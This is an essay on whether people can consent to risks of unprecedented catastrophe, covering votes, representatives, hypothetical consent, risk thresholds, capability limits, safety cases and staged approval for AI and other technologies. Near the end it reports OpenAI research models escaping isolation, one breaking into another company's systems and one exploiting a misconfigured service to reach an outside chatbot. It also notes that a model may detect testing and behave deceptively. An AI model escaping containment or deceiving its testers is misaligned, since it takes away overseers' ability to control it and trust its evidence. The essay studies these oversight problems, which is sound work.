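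Implied consent fails for an unprecedented catastrophe because people have never accepted a risk like it. Someone who drives to work every day accepts a small chance of dying in a crash, but we can't infer from this whether she would accept a small chance that everyone dies. People in Nevada had also openly refused, and as Shrader-Frechette says, it makes little sense to infer consent from someone who is refusing.

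### Putting it to a vote

Häggström proposes democratic consent as an alternative to individual consent. He thinks AI companies need it partly because advanced AI would transform work and the rest of society even if it went well. Getting it would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who were well informed about that risk. When he wrote this in August 2025, he thought neither existed.

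A majority can win a vote without having everyone's consent. Kalle Grill points out in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* that patients can't authorize an operation on another patient by majority vote. He finds that when some members of a group refuse, the number who agree isn't enough to determine whether the group consents. If a million people agree to a rule that hardly affects them because they think it will benefit a few others who don't want it, their agreement does little to justify imposing it on those few.

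Leaving out such people's support causes trouble too. Suppose a group consents to a gambling ban if at least 70% of its members want the ban for their own sake. In Grill's example, 20 of 24 members (83%) are addicted gamblers who want it. Then five people who hardly ever gamble move in, and they support the ban for the gamblers' sake. Their arrival lowers the share to 20 of 29 (69%), so the group no longer consents, although nobody has changed their mind. Grill concludes that a good rule has to depend on people's motives and what each of them would gain or lose.

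People voting on a dangerous technology would also have different motives. An investor might vote yes because she expects to get rich, and a father because his daughter has an incurable disease, but neither can waive their neighbour's right not to be killed.

The usual defence of majority rule is that losers can accept it because they may win next time. Shrader-Frechette quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who thought people should put up with unjust laws from a majority only if the burden is spread fairly evenly in the long run. Extinction would leave no long run in which to spread the burden. A permanent loss of human control would also take away the losers' chance to reverse the decision, even if governments kept holding elections.

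Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American referendum would leave out 96% of the people at risk. Children and future generations couldn't vote in any country.

Whether voters have to imagine the catastrophe depends on why their decision is supposed to bind people. If it binds them because the procedure was fair, imagination doesn't matter much, since nobody has to pass a test to vote. But the decision may also bind them because many people together tend to get things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this defence of democracy with Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. When each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

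The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 2% of the time. Anders thought everyone's imagination fails in the same way, and psychologists have found some evidence that officials and the public share biases. If so, voters' mistakes about an unprecedented catastrophe won't cancel out, and adding voters won't help. Better information might help, which is a good reason for Häggström to insist on it.

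### Leaving it to representatives

If voters choose representatives, only a few people need to study the risk. Wong describes how three writers on geoengineering, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, changed their minds. In 2009 they wanted informed consent for geoengineering research. By 2013 they thought a decision by a legitimate institution was enough, provided that the institution represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights.

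People who believe citizens should take part directly in decisions would not accept this. Wong thinks such disagreements are about which kind of democracy is best, so nobody can settle them by analysing the word "consent". That seems right, but it won't help an overseer who has to decide before political philosophers agree. It's also hard to name an existing institution that represents all eight billion people.

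Even a perfectly legitimate representative could not accept every risk on others' behalf. Suppose a trustee looks after a child's inheritance of £1 million, and someone offers her a coin toss that would either triple the money or lose it all. The bet has an expected value of £1.5 million, but she should still turn it down, because the money isn't hers and the child couldn't recover from losing it. She can know enough to refuse from a description of the bet, without imagining the child's life in poverty.

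Shrader-Frechette argues, for several reasons, that the present generation can't represent future people in consenting to a nuclear waste store. The people who benefit from nuclear power are a small minority of those who will live with the waste. Most Nevadans alive at the time didn't want the store, which suggests that later Nevadans wouldn't either. And predicting that future people will approve isn't the same as getting their approval.

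Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy would lead to different people being born. Someone who falls ill from leaking waste in the year 3000 might never have existed if the government had stored it elsewhere, so it's hard to say that the decision made her worse off. Shrader-Frechette compares the decision to a steward's failure to shut an aircraft door properly, which is wrong whoever turns out to be on board. Her conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't answer Parfit, because the passengers would have existed even if the steward had shut the door.

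Representing future people also requires some idea of what they will want. *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?* (Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn) says that we can take their interests into account only if we know what those will be. *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics* (Ekeli, 2004) argues that our responsibility to them is limited because we foresee so little. Both points matter less for catastrophes than for most policies, because we can be fairly sure that people in 2200 won't want to starve, even though we don't know what their tastes will be.

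The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes in *Representing future generations* (2010) that people today act as trustees of democracy itself, so that later citizens can still control their own collective decisions. This requires even less foresight, because a trustee could reject a serious risk of permanently losing control to AI without imagining life under it. Shrader-Frechette suggests something more practical, a publicly funded "public defender for the future" with its own technical staff and the power to challenge laws and regulations.

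### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were fully rational and did not know whether they would be rich or poor. The person deciding judges this without having to ask anyone, so the unborn can be included as easily as the living.

Wong objects that in an imaginary agreement, nobody has actually agreed to anything. Even if I would have sold you my car for £5,000 last week, you can't drive it away now and leave the money on my doorstep. Defenders can reply that an imaginary agreement shows a policy is fair, but then the fairness justifies the policy and the agreement adds nothing. Wong also doubts that everyone would accept the same conditions for the agreement, because people disagree deeply about what makes a good life.

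Hypothetical consent also makes the failure of imagination harder to notice. An overseer might ask what people would choose if they could fully imagine a global collapse. To answer, she has to know how imagining it would affect them, but she can't imagine it either. She could instead ask what they would choose given a correct description and their current values. That question is much easier to answer, but it relies on the same undemanding reading of "adequately" that makes premise 4 doubtful.

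### Justifying the risk to each person in advance

A related approach replaces the imaginary agreement with a test of whether the overseer could justify the risk to each person separately, before anyone knows the outcome. It comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose a disease kills one child in a thousand, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in a million. Every parent has good reason to want the vaccine, even though it will kill about ten children in a country with ten million children.

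This test can give different answers for different people. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person six extra months of healthy life. An eighty-year-old who expects to live another nine years loses about a month on average from the risk, which is much less than she gains, so the overseer could justify the technology to her. An eight-year-old who expects another 75 years loses about nine months on average, which is more than he gains, so the overseer could not justify it to him.

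This test doesn't require anyone to picture the catastrophe, but someone has to know the main outcomes and roughly how likely they are. It has a serious gap, because justifying a risk to each person separately leaves out what people stand to lose together. A 1% chance that everyone dies and a policy certain to kill a random 1% of people both give each person a 1% chance of death, so each person has the same complaint against either. But the second would kill 80 million people and leave the rest to carry on, while the first might end humanity.

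It also handles future people poorly. Someone who is never born can't complain that nobody justified the extinction to her, and many of those born after a collapse would not have existed without it.

### Is refusing any better informed?

If people can't validly accept the risk of a catastrophe because they can't imagine it, perhaps they can't validly refuse a technology either, because they can't imagine what they would be giving up. Someone in 1800 who voted against all further research in chemistry could not have pictured anaesthetics or antibiotics, and might have thought she was giving up only a few dyes.

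Except in emergencies, a surgeon can't operate on an individual patient who understands nothing and says nothing. Refusing surgery leaves her rights unchanged, so it doesn't require the same understanding as giving them up.

This answer is weaker for a whole society, because collective refusal needs some authority behind it, just as collective acceptance does. When a majority refuses a technology, it also refuses on behalf of the father whose daughter has an incurable disease, and he never agreed to that. *Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and that others can sometimes override it. This has some force, because a country that blocked the only way to stop a deadly heatwave elsewhere would be doing more than protecting itself.

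Another reply is that people can usually reverse a refusal. Shrader-Frechette wanted to keep nuclear waste in monitored storage above ground for about a century, so that later generations could bury it if they learned to do so safely. She quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that "Delay is preferable to error." Likewise, a society that rejects a new AI system this year can accept it in ten years, but it can't undo an extinction.

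Waiting can also cause deaths, however. Around 60 million people die every year, and if a technology would have saved some of them, approving it later won't help them. Refusal could even do irreversible harm to everyone. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. If Aaronson is right about those other threats, saying no also risks everyone's life.

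The objection shows that refusing can be a mistake, and that people who refuse should look at what they are giving up. But if neither side can picture what is at stake, the company that wants to run the risk still doesn't have anyone's agreement to it. The benefits are also often easier to imagine than the catastrophe, since most people know what it is like to be healthy and many have watched a relative die of cancer.

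### What people have been asked about AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Keeping these conditions separate is sensible, because the public doesn't have to judge the engineering and scientists don't get to decide whether everyone else should take the risk. But the statement doesn't say which public has to agree or how to find out whether it does. A referendum might count as collective consent, but a favourable opinion poll wouldn't, because people who answer a pollster's question aren't giving permission.

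Polls can still show whom people would trust to decide. The AI company Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. The most common hope, which 48% put in their top three, was that AI would cure diseases such as cancer, and the most common fear, at 64%, was losing jobs to AI. According to a Chinese report on the survey, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), 71% wanted regulation and only 15% trusted AI companies to govern what they make. That is close to an explicit refusal to let the companies decide alone.

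People in the survey were much more often worried about criminals or governments misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. They chose from a list of 20 possible harms, so they hadn't just failed to think of the second risk. Perhaps they found it hard to believe, as Dupuy would expect, or had considered it and thought it unlikely.

In a later survey, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to American adults and Anthropic's staff, and found that the public and the people building AI see its future differently. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and gives the economic growth that each group's answers implied in Anthropic's model.

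| Expectation for 2030 | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of my current work | 5% (workers) | More than half |
| Median growth in US national income that the answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. They had similar views of what AI could already do, and in both groups people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. They mainly disagreed about how capable AI would become.

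If the staff are right, most Americans would be voting on something much more powerful than they expect. They would be underestimating the benefits, and probably the dangers too. The staff may be wrong, since people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to work for an AI company. Either way, a yes vote from the public would have the same problem as Vincent's agreement to the needle, because the people asking and the people answering may not have the same thing in mind.

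Citizens' assemblies try to close such gaps by giving a random sample of people time, evidence and experts to question. In 2024, a panel of 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI policy. In late 2023, Meta and Stanford University had more than 1,500 people in four countries discuss AI chatbots, and asked them the same questions before and afterwards. This method can show what people think once they have heard the arguments, which an ordinary poll can't. Most participants in the Meta forum ended up accepting chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot.

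That is useful to know, but those people were considering how chatbots should behave, not a chance of extinction. In an assembly on extinction, the choice of experts could also sway the result, since people can change their views a lot after reading about catastrophic risks. And its members could accept the risk for others only if voters or a parliament had given them that authority. An assembly's approval is best treated as evidence of what informed citizens would accept, which makes it a much better version of hypothetical consent than an overseer's guess.

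Legislators have some authority to decide for others. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer in December 2026, described three proposals before the US Congress, none of which was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced AI models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast models' abilities grow.

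Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring consent, because an official would have to approve a model before its release. A power to block a model is weaker, since a company could treat an overworked regulator's silence as permission. But even under the bill, voters would choose legislators, legislators would create an agency, and an official in the agency would make the decision. Most voters might never hear about it. If the official approved a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone, Americans would at least have helped choose the people who gave her the job, while people in Nigeria or Indonesia would face the same risk without having had any say.

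## What can stand in for imagination when risks must be approved or refused?

An overseer who can't feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion can still follow a rule that treats them differently. Slovic concludes his work on genocide by calling for laws and institutions that compel governments to act whether or not anyone feels moved, because feelings don't keep up with the number of victims.

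His main example, the Genocide Convention, is discouraging. The United Nations adopted it in 1948, but the United States took 40 years to ratify a weakened version. Senator William Proxmire gave 3,211 speeches in favour of it, but it passed only after President Reagan backed it to make up for an embarrassing visit to a German cemetery where SS officers were buried. When Iraq was destroying its rural Kurdish population, the Reagan administration sided with Iraq. One complaint about the convention was that it didn't make clear how many deaths should trigger action. A rule that replaces feeling needs a clear trigger and someone who is required to act on it.

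Slovic wants rules that make governments intervene, but an overseer more often needs a rule for when she must stop. The simplest is a risk threshold, which forbids an activity if its probability of catastrophe exceeds a level fixed in advance.

### Three in a million

Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, apparently had a threshold for the first atomic bomb tests. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved higher than three in a million. According to her, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

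In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) can't see how anyone could have calculated such a figure. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues found it unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to fuse in a chain reaction. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no number for it. They ended by saying that more work was desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Their report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so the people who approved the test can't have read the caveat in that form.

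Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the three-in-a-million figure. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still suspects that Buck quoted Compton correctly, because Compton never asked for a correction.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk came to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Whether or not that was acceptable during a world war, the threshold seems to have had no effect on the decision. If the person who wants to go ahead also makes up the risk estimate, it will tend to fall just below the limit.

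### The safety of colliders

Kent wrote mainly about a particle collider at Brookhaven, an American laboratory. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists answered that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing such a disaster. For example, the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of being struck by cosmic rays.

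One group concluded from evidence like this that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. The other group's most cautious limit was 1 in 100,000. Kent multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive, which gave at most 120 and 60,000 expected deaths. Both figures are upper bounds, so the real risk could have been zero.

The first group added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each had a 1-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance of destroying it at some point would be about 63%. In an early draft, the second group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that claim after Kent's criticism and relied on theoretical arguments, which physicists generally find convincing. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never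 sought new authorization based on the revised paper.

Kent objects that physicists judged whether a risk estimate was small without comparing it with any agreed standard. From existing radiation policy, he derived a risk limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even giving no weight to future generations. He doesn't expect everyone to accept one figure, but he wants people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

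Outside experts are less useful if they can't publish their evidence. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give embedded outside evaluators roughly the access its own risk teams have. The evaluators would then be better informed, but the public would still be unable to check much of what they say.

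### How low should the bar be?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He thinks prominent commentators forget this when they dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative, even though wrongly ignoring such a risk would do vastly more harm than wrongly investigating it.

He uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, to show how institutions get this wrong. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on each flight, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' figure and 22% by the engineers'. The day before the launch, engineers at a supplier warned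 that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail. NASA officials objected to the warning, and the supplier's managers overruled their engineers.

For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper bound based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The table applies this and the other figures, including Scott Aaronson's tolerance for extinction from AI, to today's eight billion people.

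| Figure | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's radiation standard (per year) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
| Main collider bound (ten years) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 160 |
| Price's aviation comparison | 10⁻⁷ | 800 |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| Compton's reported threshold | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 24,000 |
| Aaronson's tolerance for AI | 2% | 160 million |

These figures cover different periods and activities, and the collider bound was never meant as a general threshold, but the largest is 20 trillion times the smallest. An overseer who is told to set a threshold therefore still has most of the decision to make. Her decision also depends on whether she counts people who don't exist yet. Häggström cites an estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people, which would raise the 8,000 deaths to 10 billion.

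A risk can be worth investigating without being grounds for forbidding a project. If the bar for forbidding were as low as the bar for investigating, a tiny chance of an enormous disaster could stop almost any project, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that we have to consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

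### One tolerance, many releases

Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and his own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it would seem acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model too. With 35 releases and independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

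1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁵ = 1 − 0.493 ≈ 51%

Aaronson's 2% covers continued AI development as a whole, so this doesn't refute him. If the risks are independent, each of 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700, to keep the total at 2%. But the risks may not be independent. If all 35 models shared one flaw that would either cause a disaster at the first release or never, the total would stay at 2% even if each release carried a 2% risk. That assumption seems optimistic, because later models will have abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

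An overseer who judges one application at a time could approve all 35 without breaking her own rule. She would need a limit on the total risk, and overseers in other countries would have to share that limit, because an extinction would affect everyone.

### Who supplies the probability?

A threshold is useless unless someone can tell which side of it a risk falls on, and Häggström thinks nobody has reliable probabilities for new AI models. Price replies that AI differs from other cases only in degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on, and risk managers often have to work with rough, contested estimates from experts. He says there is no alternative to using such estimates when a choice can't be avoided.

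He is right that rough estimates can be better than none. But the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas nobody has seen a civilization partly damaged by runaway AI.

A better reply is that the rule can specify what to do when there is no good estimate. Häggström argues that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. An overseer following this rule refuses unless the developer can establish that the probability is below the threshold, so she doesn't need to know the probability herself.

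That works only if she can trust the developer's argument. Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then:

(0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is about a thousand times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A long argument is reliable enough to establish a limit like 10⁻¹⁵ only if its conclusion would survive most of the mistakes it might contain. Kent accepts that sufficiently reassuring arguments may be impossible to find. If so, his standard would forbid anything that could credibly cause a catastrophe, perhaps including technologies that would protect people from others.

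### Limits on what a system can do

AI companies mostly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for abilities instead of probabilities. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a computer network without estimating the chance of human extinction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

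This kind of threshold has affected what OpenAI does. In August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest model for two weeks. But somebody still has to decide what counts as "sufficiently minimized", and nobody outside OpenAI has to agree with that decision. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

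In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that several companies could adopt, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, though *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that they left the exact threshold open.

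Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve and objecting to loss as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks such as writing code. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall ability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149.

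Kaplan also thinks companies could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train and test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. These are good reasons to measure several things at once, as he proposes. Companies can't yet compare their loss figures directly because each calculates loss with its own code, so a common limit would also need a common test.

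Setting a limit on ability still requires some judgment about probability. Whoever decides that a score of 150 is acceptable and 160 isn't must have some view about how dangerous each would be, even if nobody writes it down. The advantage of a limit is that people can argue about the danger once, before a particular product and its profits are at stake.

### Making the developer argue

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in the technical report that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed". Häggström notes how closely this resembles the end of the Konopinski report. In both cases, people went ahead while admitting that they hadn't finished checking.

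A safety case can help a reviewer judge a risk without picturing the disaster. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. For instance, a developer might claim that a model can't do serious harm during training because it can't reach the internet and monitors would catch it if it did. The developer would then give evidence for each of those two supporting claims. A reviewer can challenge the weakest part, for example by pointing out that nobody has tested the monitors.

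OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training of this kind. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI systems become more complex with each new level of ability and are hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear power. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also be able to detect when people are testing it, so the evidence in a safety case may come from the system whose honesty is in question.

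### Approving in steps

An overseer can also approve a small step, see what happens and then decide about the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a catastrophic flaw, and a contained trial would reveal such a flaw four times out of five. If the trial finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the trial can't cause the catastrophe itself and that the model behaves the same way in trials as it does in later use. Testing an atomic bomb that could ignite the atmosphere would violate the first assumption, and a deceptive AI system might violate the second.

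Steps that can be undone are worth more than equally promising steps that can't, because an overseer can still act on what she learns afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch the model off. If the company publishes the files needed to run the model, other people will make copies, and the company can't get them all back.

What happens when overseers do nothing also matters. If an approval lasts until someone withdraws it, the activity continues even when the overseer is busy or unmoved, whereas an approval that expires every six months makes the developer come back with new evidence.

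In November 2026, OpenAI described its own stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside research and another before its public release. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. The danger rises greatly at the second stage, staff use, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code.

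OpenAI tightened these requirements after one of its research models escaped isolation in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 20 September an AI agent in training got out by a different route, exploiting a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

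The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported a rule that handles this delay better by stopping a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It's unclear whether the rule covered the September job, which ran much longer than 30 minutes.

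### Inventing disasters and pricing them

None of these procedures identifies the disasters an overseer should look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of them. One group would invent detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, and then the process would start again.

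The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. Although no such attack has ever happened, the US government asked insurers in 2024 to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

The basic calculation is the expected yearly loss, which is how often a disaster happens multiplied by how much it costs. If the underwriters expected such a bomb once in 2,000 years and put the damage at $100 billion, the expected loss would be $50 million a year. If analysts who never did the exercise had a 20% chance of thinking of the bomb themselves, they would on average leave out 80% of that loss, or $40 million a year.

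Separating the writers from the underwriters matters because people who write a frightening story may come to believe it. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can decide its probability is close to zero. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, their inflated estimates could lead a regulator to ban something safe.

Their model assumes that the underwriters' estimates of damage are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors average out. That is doubtful for unprecedented events, since officials and the public seem to share many biases and there are no claims with which to correct them. The Atlanta exercise was also easier than the task they propose, because insurers mainly had to estimate how much they would lose, not how likely the attack was. And money is a poor measure of extinction, since no one would survive to be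 compensated.

### How the procedures handle the three limits

| Procedure | Limit of experience | Limit of feeling | Limit of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Matters when someone sets the figure, not when she applies it | Helps a lot, because arithmetic doesn't go numb | Doesn't help, because an outcome nobody has listed gets no probability |
| Limit on ability | Hardly matters | Helps, if the limit can't be waived on the day | Helps with unforeseen uses of a known ability |
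| Safety case | Hardly matters | Helps, because the reviewer checks evidence | Helps only where a claim covers routes that nobody has listed |
| Approval in steps | Small failures give people some experience | May make it worse, since a clean record is reassuring | Helps most, if the first surprise is survivable |
| Scenarios and underwriting | A good story conveys a little | Keeps fear away from the estimate | Shortens the list of missing outcomes without showing how many remain |

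The limit of feeling is the easiest of the three to get around. An overseer can refuse a risk above an agreed threshold without feeling anything about eight billion deaths, as long as she can't quietly raise the threshold when an attractive application arrives.

People's limited experience becomes a problem again when they choose the figure, because they need to know how bad a collapse of civilization would be compared with the benefits they would give up. So they still need survivors' accounts as well as a risk analyst's numbers. They also need the authority to choose for everyone else, which none of these procedures gives them.

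The limit of awareness is much harder to overcome. OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape because they were watching for any contact with the internet, so nobody had to foresee the route. Overseers could use this approach more widely by forbidding a result instead of listing its causes, but someone has to know which result to forbid. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may underestimate how much they are still missing, while people who have worked through none might assume they are missing a lot. An overseer with a list of fifty priced disasters should therefore still keep a reserve for unknown outcomes.
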